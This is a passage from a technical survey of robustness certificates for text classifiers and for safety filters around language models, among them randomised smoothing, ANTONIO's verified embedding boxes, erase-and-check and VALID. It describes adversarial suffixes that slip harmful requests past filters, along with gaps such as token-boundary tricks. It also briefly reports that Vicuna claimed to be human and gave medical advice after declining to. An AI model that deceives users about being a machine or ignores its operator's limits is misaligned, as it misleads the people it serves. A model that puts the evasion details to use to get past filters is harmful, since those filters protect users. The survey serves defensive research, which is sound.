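where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, p = 0.99 and p′ = 0.01, the distance is 2.33. Strong noise makes training difficult. At σ = 1.5, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 50%, no better than guessing, until Zhang and colleagues first trained it with weak noise, which raised it to 84%.

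Random noise brings back the embedding gap because the formula limits how far the vectors may move, not how many words may appear. An inserted word is covered only if its vector is close enough to the one it replaces, usually that of padding or a word cut off at the end. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that certificates of this kind typically fail to cover edits of any size.

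For deletion, *Text-CRS* shuffles the text and replaces random words with zero vectors, which allows it to count deleted words directly.

Zhang and colleagues tested *Text-CRS* on 500 texts, using 100,000 randomised copies of each, at 99.9% confidence. With BERT on IMDB and weak noise, they report certified accuracies of 89.6% for synonyms, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. They give no radius for these figures, and separate curves show that certified accuracy falls as the radius grows and then drops abruptly to zero. The figures therefore cannot be compared with *SAFER*'s 87.35%, which covers every combination of synonyms. *Text-CRS* does not outperform other methods in every comparison, as its paper states. On IMDB with BERT and strong noise, CISS certified 84.0% of reviews and *Text-CRS* 78.8%.

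### Certificates for edit distance

*RS-Del* (2023) removes words or other tokens from the copies completely instead of masking them. Two texts of different lengths can then produce identical copies, so the certificate can also cover insertions and deletions. Each word disappears independently with probability p. If the winning label has a probability of at least μ, the effect of r edits is easy to bound:

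- **Replacements.** The copies are unaffected if all r replaced words disappear, which happens with probability pʳ. The winning label keeps at least μ − (1 − pʳ).
- **Insertions.** If all r inserted words disappear, the remaining copies have the same distribution as those of the original text. The label keeps at least μ · pʳ.
- **Deletions.** The shortened text produces the same copies as the original does when those r words disappear. At most a share 1 − μ of the original's copies get another label, and in the worst case all of these are among the copies without the r words. The label keeps at least 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ.

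With p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and two labels, the certificate covers 5 replacements, 6 insertions or 21 deletions. For any mixture of the three, it covers 5 edits, because replacements have the lowest limit. This equals the masking result for the 20-word sentence, but the set now also includes longer and shorter texts.

*RS-Del* handled two labels, and *CERT-ED* extended the method to more than two. Both use the same deletion rate for all texts, which limits the certified radius. At a rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote certifies at most six replacements, because 0.9⁷ is less than one half. A higher rate could work for long texts, since a few dozen words out of a thousand may still be enough to identify the label.

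*AdaptDel* therefore raises the rate with length so that the copies of long texts keep about the same number of words. For IMDB this number is 23 and the rate never falls below 90%. A 1,000-word review gets a rate of 97.7%, which raises the limit from 6 replacements to 29.

An insertion or deletion now also changes the deletion rate, so the simple bounds above no longer apply. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues prove a bound for two texts with different deletion rates. It depends only on the lengths of the texts and the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The verifier then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the radius. A variant, AdaptDel+, searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each range of text lengths.

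They tested the methods with RoBERTa, using 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it with 95% confidence. The table gives accuracy, then the average number of word edits certified, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Data | Ordinary RoBERTa | *CERT-ED* | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings | 69.3% | 58.6% / 0.75 | 57.0% / 0.99 | 56.2% / 0.77 |
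| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3% / 2.35 | 88.0% / 2.86 | 88.1% / 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8% / 5.03 | 97.7% / 6.25 | 96.9% / 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2% / 4.94 | 97.9% / 5.65 | 95.1% / 10.69 |

*CERT-ED*'s average on spam is already close to its limit of six, so a variable rate helps a lot there. On Yelp, where reviews with neighbouring star ratings may differ by only a few words, smoothing lowers accuracy by over ten points and certifies less than one edit on average.

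The paper also reports that the number of texts in the median certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by several million, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about four or five more edits, and most of the added texts are nonsense.

Except on Yelp, these average radii are larger than the one or two characters that LipsLev certifies, and they count whole words. But computing them takes thousands of runs of the classifier, while LipsLev needs only one. In actual attacks on 200 IMDB reviews, AdaptDel kept 57.5% accuracy under BERT-Attack, compared with 6.0% for FreeLB, a form of adversarial training. Under BAE-I, which also inserts words, AdaptDel kept 66.0% and FreeLB 73.0%.

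### Filling in the gaps for language models

The methods above usually train the base classifier on altered copies, because an ordinary classifier performs poorly on a text with most of its words missing. Users of a commercial language model may not be able to retrain it. Self-denoised smoothing (2024) instead uses a language model to fill in the masked words before classifying the copy.

Filling in the masked words with a language model keeps the masking certificate valid as long as the model sees only the masked text. If the mask hides every replaced word, the masked versions of the original and altered text are identical, so the model fills them in the same way. *CluCERT* points out two practical drawbacks: nothing checks whether the new words fit the meaning, and filling in a thousand copies takes a lot of computation.

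*CluCERT* (December 2025) replaces the language model with synonyms from WordNet and similar words from embeddings, which makes the process about 6.8 times faster. It also shortens the input to its most important words, groups the altered copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. With ChatGPT-3.5, 1,000 copies per text and 95% confidence, it reports these average certified numbers of replaced words:

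| Method | SST | AG News | GSM8K (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These numbers are not worst-case guarantees, for four separate reasons.

The masking bound requires the masked copies of the original and altered texts to be identical whenever the mask hides all the replaced words. *CluCERT*'s proof assumes that they are, but its procedure fills each gap with a substitute for the hidden word. In the paper's example, an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite" in a comment about an airline. If the mask hides this word, the original may get "considerate" and the altered text "courteous". The attacker's change still affects what the classifier receives, so Δ understates its effect. *SAFER* avoids this error by calculating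 how much the substitutes for the two words overlap.

*CluCERT* also multiplies Δ by a factor γ. The proof defines γ as the largest probability, over all pairs of texts, that a visible change alters the label. For a deterministic classifier, γ is therefore 1 if any visible change can alter the label. The experiments instead set γ to roughly the winning label's share of the vote, assuming that this share is the same whether or not a copy shows the replaced words. RanMASK uses the same approximation, and in both cases it fails when the attacker picks the most informative words.

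Grouping the copies causes a further problem, because Δ is a share of all copies, not of the largest group. Suppose the winning label has 70% of all possible copies and Δ is 0.3. The guaranteed share after an attack is 40%, so there is no certificate. Now suppose the largest group contains 60% of the copies, and 95% of these have the winning label. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 65%, and the certificate appears to hold. But 30% of all copies is half of the group, and if the attack changes the winning label on that many copies in the group, the label's share there falls to 45%. An attack may also change which group is the largest. *CluCERT*'s theorem about grouping shows that a higher vote share gives a larger radius under the original formula, but not that the formula still holds after the filtering.

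Finally, *CluCERT* measures the radius on text that a language model has shortened, while an attacker would edit the full text. Replacing one word in the full text could change which other words the model keeps, so one edit may become several in the shortened version.

For a certificate to be valid, the method would have to fill the gaps using only the visible words, set γ to 1, count all the copies and bound the effect of edits on the shortening step. Even then, the certificate would cover replacing a number in a maths problem, which usually changes the correct answer.

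*CluCERT* may still be a useful defence. In tests with the open model Vicuna on SST, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3% of sentences with CluCERT, compared with 44.6% with self-denoised smoothing and 52.3% with RanMASK. On AG News, the rates were 29.8%, 34.4% and 47.1%, respectively.

### What the guarantee applies to, and what it costs

| Method | Changes covered | Model and data | Copies and confidence | Reported result |
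|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFER* | synonyms for every word | BERT, IMDB | 5,000; 99% | 87.35% certified accuracy |
| Zeng and colleagues | any replacement of up to d words | RoBERTa, AG News | 5,000; 95% | d = 5 for half of the articles; 4 after correcting the count |
| Zhang and colleagues | four word operations | BERT, IMDB | 100,000; 99.9% | 89.6% to 92.2%, no radius given |
| Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues | up to r word edits | RoBERTa, IMDB | 4,000; 95% | average r = 2.86 |
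| *CluCERT* | any replacement of up to d words | ChatGPT-3.5, AG News | 1,000; 95% | average d = 3.51, not a valid worst-case bound |

Smoothing has certified much larger models than interval bounds or linear relaxation have, because it needs only the base classifier's predictions. It works regardless of how many layers the model has, how it splits words into tokens or whether its weights are public. However, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who certifies a smoothed BERT and then deploys ordinary BERT to save time has no guarantee.

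Even an operator who deploys the smoothed classifier can only estimate its answer from a limited number of random copies. In the 20-word example, a certificate for five replacements guarantees only that the right label has a probability of at least 0.503. If an attack reduced the probability to that level, a vote over 1,000 copies would choose the wrong label about 42% of the time. The operator can refuse to answer when the vote is close, but the attacker would still have prevented an answer. Requiring a larger margin in the certificate would reduce this problem but also make the certified radius smaller.

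The stated confidence applies to each text separately. At 95%, a procedure that certified 1,000 texts could issue up to 50 false certificates on average, although the number should be much lower if most votes are far from the threshold. Raising the confidence reduces the lower bound only slightly. If 4,800 of 5,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.955 at 95% confidence and about 0.945 when the permitted chance of error is one in a million, so there is little reason to accept a 5% risk of error for each text.

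The number of model runs is a bigger obstacle. On an A100 graphics processor, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues took 13.3 seconds to certify an IMDB review from 5,000 copies with RanMASK, 3.3 seconds with *CERT-ED* and 2.9 seconds with AdaptDel. Deletion is faster than masking because it makes the copies shorter. These times are acceptable for testing a classifier before deployment. But a deployed classifier needs a separate vote for every message, and 1,000 calls to a large language model would cost far more than one.

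## Verifying regions of a sentence-embedding space

Smoothing can certify a large language model, but each certificate takes thousands of runs of the model. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the language model out of the proof, keeping Sentence-BERT fixed as an encoder and verifying only the small classifier that takes its vectors as input. The Python library of the same name rewords the sentences, draws regions around their vectors, trains the classifier and writes the queries in the verifiers' standard formats. In 2025, Casadio and colleagues extended the experiments to medical queries, paraphrases and more verifiers. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still includes a benchmark built this way.

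Casadio and colleagues say they leave the encoder out of the proof because BERT is too large for α,β-CROWN, which can handle only networks with tens of millions of parameters. But the encoder in most of their experiments, a compact relative of BERT, has only 22 million parameters, so size cannot be the whole explanation. A proof through this encoder would probably still fail, because it is a transformer and bounds on transformers loosen with every layer.

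### The embedding gap

The term "embedding gap" covers two separate problems. The first, which also arises with word vectors, is that most vectors don't correspond to any sentence. The second is that nobody can run a sentence encoder backwards to turn an arbitrary vector into a sentence, which makes it impossible to list the sentences in a verified region.

This also makes failed proofs hard to interpret. A verifier's counterexample is a vector of 30 numbers, and there may be no message a user could type that produces it. Such a counterexample is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a misclassified sentence.

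Sentences with different meanings can also lie close together, because encoders learn from examples which sentences are similar and they make mistakes. In the 2025 experiments, "You a chump" fell inside a region meant to contain only questions about a chatbot's identity. A proof over such a region guarantees that the classifier will misclassify the insult as an identity question.

Compressing the vectors can make this worse. Sentence-BERT produces 384 numbers per sentence, and ANTONIO reduces them with principal component analysis, keeping the directions in which the data vary most. The classifier in the 2025 paper takes 30 numbers as input. Two sentences that differ only in the 354 discarded directions become the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart.

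### From a sentence to a region

An ε-ball allows the same shift in every direction, whatever the sentence means. Casadio and colleagues instead build semantic regions, in which rewordings of the sentence determine how far each coordinate may move.

1. Reword the sentence, either with simple rules for typos and word changes or with a language model. For paraphrases they first used Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences, and later Vicuna.
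2. Embed the original and its rewordings.
3. Rotate the vectors so that the directions in which the data spread most line up with the coordinate axes.
4. Draw a box by taking the lowest and the highest value of each coordinate.

Changing the words of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" in six ways produces six new sentences, including "Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?". Embedding these and the original gives seven vectors. The box around them has 2³⁰ corners, or just over a billion, but only seven points in the box are known to represent sentences.

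The rotation uses singular value decomposition. Let X be a matrix with one embedded sentence per row. The decomposition writes it as

X = U Σ Vᵀ,

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the data extend along them. Multiplying X by V expresses each sentence in these directions, and the box for coordinate j then runs from the smallest to the largest entry in column j of XV.

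The four two-dimensional vectors (0, 0), (2, 2), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) lie along a diagonal. An upright box containing them must run from 0 to 2 in both coordinates, so its area is 4. A box rotated to align with the diagonal needs to measure only 2.83 by 0.28, an area of 0.8. A sentence from another class at (1.8, 0.3) would be inside the upright box but outside the rotated one.

ANTONIO rotates the whole dataset once, before it draws any boxes. The rewordings of a single sentence may spread in different directions from the dataset as a whole, which would leave the box around them loose. Each box could instead have its own rotation, because the classifier's first layer is affine and its weights could absorb the rotation. Casadio and colleagues tested only rotated boxes, so their results do not show how much the rotation helps.

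### Why the regions are boxes

The tightest convex region around a set of points is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because the computation it requires grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. In 30 dimensions, this is 7¹⁵, or almost 5 trillion, for 7 points and about 10⁵³ for the 3,400 identity questions in their data.

That difficulty comes from computing the faces of the hull, which a verifier may not need. Any point in the hull of seven vectors is a weighted sum of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. One could use these weights as the network's inputs and add an affine layer that converts them into a vector. The verifier would then have to handle the constraint that the inputs sum to 1, but it would not have to compute any faces.

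Zonotopes usually fit the points better than boxes do, but Casadio and colleagues left them out of most experiments because the leading complete verifiers do not accept them as input regions. A tool that accepts only boxes could still verify a zonotope if an extra affine layer were added in front of the classifier. The noise terms that define a zonotope each range from −1 to 1, so together they form a box, which the added layer would map to the zonotope.

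### One region for many sentences

A single box around all the identity questions would cover far more messages than a box around one question. It would also contain sentences from the other class, so Casadio and colleagues shrink it. For each such sentence, their algorithm moves one side of the box just past it, choosing the side that cuts off the fewest identity questions.

The shrunk boxes were bound to fail verification because the algorithm moves the side only e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴, past the unwanted sentence. The box therefore still contains vectors almost identical to that sentence. A classifier that labels the sentence correctly gives these vectors the same label, which is the wrong one for the box. A box could pass only if the classifier mislabelled the sentence or changed its label within 10⁻⁴⁴ of it. A wider margin would remove this obstacle but would exclude more of the wanted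 sentences.

They also divided the sentences into 50 to 250 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, and drew a box around each cluster. These boxes are much smaller, and shrinking them can remove any unwanted sentences that remain. The verifier ERAN proved at most 4.1% of the boxes robust for an ordinary classifier and 6% after adversarial training. ERAN is incomplete, so some of the boxes it failed to verify may still be robust, but regions of this size are evidently hard to certify. The main experiments therefore use one box per sentence.

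### Adversarial training inside the boxes

Casadio and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, to search each box for a vector that the classifier gets wrong. The search starts from a given vector x and repeats the step

x ← proj( x + γ · sign(∇L(x)) ).

The sign of ∇L, the slope of the loss, shows whether raising or lowering a coordinate increases the loss. Each coordinate moves by the step size γ in that direction, and "proj" moves the vector to the nearest point of the box if the step took it outside. The classifier then trains on the final vector, with the label of the original sentence.

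For an ε-ball, one step size works for every coordinate because all sides of the cube are equally long. A semantic box might be 0.4 wide in one coordinate and 0.02 in another. A step of 0.05 would overshoot the narrow side but cover only an eighth of the wide one. Casadio and colleagues therefore give each coordinate its own step size.

Like any attack, the search may miss the worst vector in a box. Certified training with interval bounds would avoid this problem and take little compute for such a small classifier, but Casadio and colleagues did not try it.

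They compared adversarial training with data augmentation, which simply adds the reworded sentences to the training data.

### How many regions could be proved

The experiments used two datasets. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 messages, of which 2,720 ask whether the user is talking to a machine, 3,400 do not and 680 are ambiguous. Casadio and colleagues grouped the ambiguous messages with those that ask, since disclosing unnecessarily that the system is a machine does less harm than failing to disclose it when asked. The Medical dataset contains 1,417 medical queries, collected from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs, and 1,500 other messages. Its original labels also grade the medical queries by risk, but few queries have serious grades, so the classifier only has to decide whether a message is a medical query.

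For each dataset, they trained classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units and tried to verify the boxes around the positive sentences (identity questions or medical queries). The table shows the verifiability of four kinds of box, measured with the complete verifier Marabou. "Words/Polyjuice" means changes to words for R-U-A-Robot and Polyjuice paraphrases for Medical.

| Training | R-U-A-Robot, word changes | R-U-A-Robot, repeated characters | Medical, repeated characters | Medical, Polyjuice |
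|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 9.5% | 66.8% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation, typos | 13.9% | 15.5% | 42.5% | 49.7% |
| Augmentation, words/Polyjuice | 11.3% | 8.8% | 44.2% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial, typo boxes | 41.9% | 45.9% | 78.0% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial, words/Polyjuice boxes | 45.1% | 37.5% | 83.5% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial, ε-cubes | 41.9% | 32.8% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

The two ordinary classifiers have similar test accuracy, 93.6% for R-U-A-Robot and 94.5% for Medical, but their verifiability differs widely. This is probably because R-U-A-Robot contains near misses, which may leave its identity questions so close to the class boundary that even a small box crosses it.

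Adversarial training raised the best figure for R-U-A-Robot from about 12% to 46%, and for Medical from 67% to 83%, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy matters here because a classifier that labelled every message positive would pass every box. The classifier trained on word-change boxes still labelled 92.4% of the R-U-A-Robot test messages correctly, and the one trained on Polyjuice boxes 93.5% of the Medical ones.

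Casadio and colleagues conclude that data augmentation lowers verifiability. That holds for every kind of Medical box, but Marabou's results for R-U-A-Robot are mixed. There, adding typos to the training data raised verifiability for every type of semantic box, while adding word changes lowered it for almost all of them. Augmentation trains the classifier only at the added points, so the decision boundary may still cut through the space between them.

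They also conclude that training on semantic boxes works because the boxes contain information about meaning, but the evidence for this is weaker. Training on plain ε-cubes produced most of the improvement for word changes and for repeated characters in medical queries. It did much worse on Polyjuice paraphrases, at 66.2% compared with 82.2% for semantic boxes, so knowing the rewordings seems to help most when they differ a lot from the original.

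These percentages are not certified accuracies of the kind that Jia and colleagues report, which were measured on reviews outside the training data. Casadio and colleagues drew their boxes around training sentences, and adversarial training used boxes around those same sentences. For Medical, there were 989 boxes, one for each medical query in the training data. Boxes around queries outside the training data might be harder to verify.

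Verifiability also depends on the type of rewording. When each box had to contain typos, word changes and Vicuna's paraphrases together, the best verifiability fell to 21.9% for R-U-A-Robot and 73.5% for Medical. Without the cosine-similarity filter, the same encoder reached 15.9% and 70.6%.

Polyjuice generates counterfactuals, altered versions of a sentence that may differ from it in meaning. The annotators who judged the other rewordings did not check Polyjuice's output, so some of the boxes behind the 82.2% may contain sentences that should have a different label.

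### Comparing the verifiers

For the classifier trained on Polyjuice boxes, Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on the Medical Polyjuice regions:

| Verifier | Region | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | boxes | 29.10% |

ERAN uses linear relaxation, and CORA passes zonotopes and other shapes through the network. Both are incomplete, so they leave some cases undecided. Marabou and α,β-CROWN can settle these cases by splitting them according to whether a ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. Once this is fixed for every ReLU, the classifier is an affine function, which is easy to check exactly. In the worst case, 128 ReLUs give 2¹²⁸ combinations to check. Most ReLUs need no split, because the bounds already show whether their input is positive or negative, or because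 the proof succeeds before the verifier reaches them.

In Casadio and colleagues' results, α,β-CROWN achieves verifiability 6.2 percentage points higher than Marabou. In the text, however, they write that Marabou achieves higher verifiability because of its algorithm's precision, and the published version still contains this claim.

Two complete and sound verifiers with unlimited time must agree on every box, so precision could not explain a gap between them. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, Marabou failed to decide at least 6.2% of the boxes, or about 61 of the 989, most likely because it ran out of time. α,β-CROWN can use graphics processors to compute its bounds quickly, so it may have completed more splits within the time limit. Differences in rounding or settings could also contribute.

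Casadio and colleagues give neither the time limits nor the number of undecided boxes, so this explanation remains a guess. The missing numbers also affect the comparison of training methods, because if Marabou often timed out on the ordinary classifier, part of the rise from 12% to 46% may reflect easier proofs rather than greater robustness. It is also unknown how many of the 11.6% of boxes that α,β-CROWN did not prove contain a counterexample.

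Incomplete verifiers can understate robustness by much more. For the R-U-A-Robot classifier trained on word-change boxes, ERAN proved 10.8% of these boxes robust and Marabou proved 45.1%. At least a third of the boxes were therefore robust but ERAN could not prove it, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

The two CORA results differ for another reason, since one is for boxes and the other for zonotopes. A zonotope can leave out more of the empty space where the classifier might fail, so proving 55.73% of the zonotopes is not directly comparable to proving 29.10% of the boxes. The difference suggests that the shape of the region matters a great deal. Casadio and colleagues expect that Marabou and α,β-CROWN would also prove more regions with zonotopes, and adding an affine layer in front of the classifier could test this.

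### The encoder is not verified

The proof covers only the classifier, but a message first passes through the encoder, the reduction to 30 numbers and the rotation. The proof therefore does not guarantee that "r u a bot" produces a vector in the box around "Are you a robot?".

An operator can check whether a message falls inside the box by encoding it and comparing its 30 coordinates with the sides of the box. But running the classifier on the encoded message gives the label directly. The seven rewordings used to draw the box can also be checked this way, in seven runs. The proof adds information only about messages that nobody has tried, and how many of these fall inside the boxes has to be measured.

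The certificates of Jia and colleagues have no such gap between text and region, because they use a separate box for each word, and together these boxes cover every combination of substitutes. A sentence encoder mixes all the words into one vector, so a box that covers each change separately may not cover the changes combined. For example, a box may contain the vectors of "Are you a robt?" and "Arre you a robot?" but not the vector of "Arre you a robt?"

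The choice of encoder also affects verifiability. Casadio and colleagues tried two larger encoders based on GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On the boxes that combine all the rewordings, verifiability with these encoders was at most 11.6% for R-U-A-Robot and 24.9% for Medical, compared with 21.9% and 73.5% for the encoder with 22 million parameters. They attribute this to the volume of the boxes, which is 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger. In 30 dimensions, that means sides about 54 to 68 times as long. The larger encoders may produce vectors with larger coordinates, in which case the volumes alone do not show that their boxes are less precise.

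Any change to the encoder's weights moves the vectors of all sentences, so an operator who updates the encoder has to redraw the boxes and verify the classifier again, even if the classifier has not changed.

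## Certificates for safety filters around language models

Complete verifiers can handle at most tens of millions of parameters, and Casadio and colleagues doubt they will ever scale to today's language models, which have billions. Researchers have therefore turned to verifying the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful or sensitive content. These classifiers can be tiny. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, describes probes that reuse numbers the language model has already computed, so no second model has to read the text.

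### A verified filter in front of a chatbot

Casadio and colleagues propose placing a small verified classifier in front of the language model. If the classifier labels a message as critical, such as a request for medical advice, a rule-based system with tightly controlled replies answers instead. They verify only the regions around critical messages, because missing a critical message is worse than a false alarm.

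To test whether a language model could do the filtering itself, they also instructed Vicuna to give a fixed reply to every critical query. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed queries and false alarms, was 55% for identity questions and 64% for medical ones. Small trained classifiers using the 22-million-parameter encoder scored between 91% and 95%. Vicuna claimed to be human in at least five cases, and it sometimes declined to give medical advice and then gave it. Vicuna dates from 2023, so a current model would probably do much better, but its replies would still have no guarantee.

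Casadio and colleagues suggest using the verified regions with the classifier, which can catch critical messages outside the regions. In operation, however, checking the verified regions catches no additional messages, because the classifier already labels every point in them as critical. It would be more useful to check messages against the regions that failed verification and also send any matches to the rule-based system, since the classifier may mislabel some of them.

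### Erase-and-check

An attacker can often get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of apparent nonsense. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to recognise harmful requests. The resulting filter caught all 120 test requests, but none of them after an automated attack added 20 tokens to each.

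Their defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It raises an alarm if the filter flags any of these versions. Write H(P) = 1 if the filter flags prompt P and 0 otherwise, and E(P) for the result of erase-and-check. If an attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens to P, then

E(P + α) ≥ H(P),

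because one of the shortened versions is P itself. In the paper's example, six nonsense words follow a request for instructions for making explosives. After six erasures only the request remains, and the filter judges it as if there had been no attack.

The proof makes no assumptions about the filter's weights, size or architecture. The certified detection rate is the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter catches. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT. Neither figure depends on d. Catching all 120 prompts implies, with 95% confidence, that DistilBERT's true rate on similar prompts is at least 97.5%.

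Randomised smoothing would give a weaker result here because it needs a majority. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify at most d/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check can label a prompt harmful when only one version is flagged, because it certifies only harmful prompts and there is no need to prove that an attacker cannot make a harmless message look harmful.

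The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and up to six additions:

| Where the tokens may go | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| Together, anywhere in the prompt | 586 |
| Separately, anywhere in the prompt | about 1.27 billion |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds when up to 30 adversarial tokens could appear as one block, and 28 seconds when up to six could appear separately. The prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, so checking real conversations would take much longer.

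Checking only a random 30% of the shortened prompts still caught over 90% of the attacked requests, in less than 0.03 seconds each. The sample contains the original request only 30% of the time, so most of these detections must have come from versions that still included part of the nonsense. This variant works well against the attack tested, but it has no certificate.

Each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If each check of a harmless text had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 586 checks would produce at least one 44% of the time. The measured rates were much lower. When checking for text added at the end, erase-and-check wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and at most 2% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of harmless prompts, and had told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request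 was short and incomplete.

However, the harmless prompts were easy to classify. ChatGPT wrote them, and typical examples ask about Marie Curie or solar energy. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are harder, and the guarantee makes false alarms unavoidable for some of them. If the filter flags "How do I build a bomb", erase-and-check must also flag "How do I build a bomb shelter?", because the perturbation set contains every continuation of up to d tokens, including those that make the request harmless. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* gives the example of a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger.

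The guarantee also has a gap where the added text meets the request. The proof treats the two as separate lists of tokens, but a user types a single string. If an attacker adds "ard" directly after "bomb", the tokenizer may not split "bombard" after "bomb", and erasing whole tokens may then never restore the original request. Erasing characters instead would close this gap but require more checks.

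Erase-and-check offers no protection if the attacker rewords the request or surrounds it with a story longer than d tokens.

### Later certificates for prompts and answers

Smoothing can certify a filter against changes to the request itself. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certifies a smoothed GPT-4o detector of harmful prompts against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt, which is fewer than rewording a request usually takes. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average is 6.41 when the attacker can change only a suffix.

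SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses to the altered versions. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success rates instead decline gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with a failure probability estimated from known attacks. This makes the certificate more realistic, but it might not hold for a new attack whose success rate declines differently. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) theoretically analyses smoothing defences in general.

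Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, screen the answers instead of the prompts. Their method, VALID, is meant to keep a chatbot on one subject, such as medicine. It adds a small language model, the guide, trained only on that subject. When the main model proposes an answer y to a prompt x, VALID accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where L and G are the probabilities that the main model and the guide give to the answer, N is its length in tokens and k sets the strictness. After T rejected answers, VALID declines to reply. It therefore produces any particular answer y with probability at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y), whatever the prompt. An attacker cannot change this bound, because the guide never sees the prompt.

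Suppose that k = 2, which allows a ratio of 4 per token, and that the main model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token 0.05, the ratio is 2 and VALID accepts the answer. For an answer on another subject, the guide might give each token 0.01, so the ratio is 10 and VALID rejects it. VALID would accept this answer only if an attacker's prompt made the main model very unlikely to generate it. With T = 1, the probability that VALID returns the answer is at most (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

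In a test on medical questions, Emde and colleagues set a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every answer in a collection of off-topic answers. VALID then wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic answers, and the score on the PubMedQA benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

The bound applies separately to each exact wording of an answer. If a forbidden answer can be worded in 100,000 ways, each with a bound of 10⁻⁵, the bounds add up to 1 and so don't limit the chance of the model giving that answer in some form. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum over all forbidden answers is intractable. They also note that the guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine but cannot ensure that its advice is sound.

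### Boxes around the activations of harmful prompts

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) returned to geometric regions. They trained three toxicity classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a transformer turns the text into a vector x, called its activation. A final layer computes z = w·x + b, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

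They collected the activations of 10,000 harmful prompts from the Toxigen dataset and drew boxes around them, rotated as in ANTONIO. A box passes if every point in it scores above τ. Since the sigmoid always rises with z, it is enough to find the lowest z in the box. If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, this is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Each coordinate takes the lower end of its range if its weight is positive and the upper end if its weight is negative. This is interval bound propagation through one layer, and it is exact for the box because each coordinate appears only once. It requires no solver, even for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B.

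For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. Then z_min = 2 · 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. The box passes at a threshold of 0.48 and fails at 0.80.

The failure may come from an empty corner of the box, as with the box around "good", "fine" and "nice". If this box was drawn around two harmful prompts with activations (1, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), the prompts score 0.82 and 0.99, and only the corner (1, 1.5) scores below 0.80.

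### What the failed boxes add to testing

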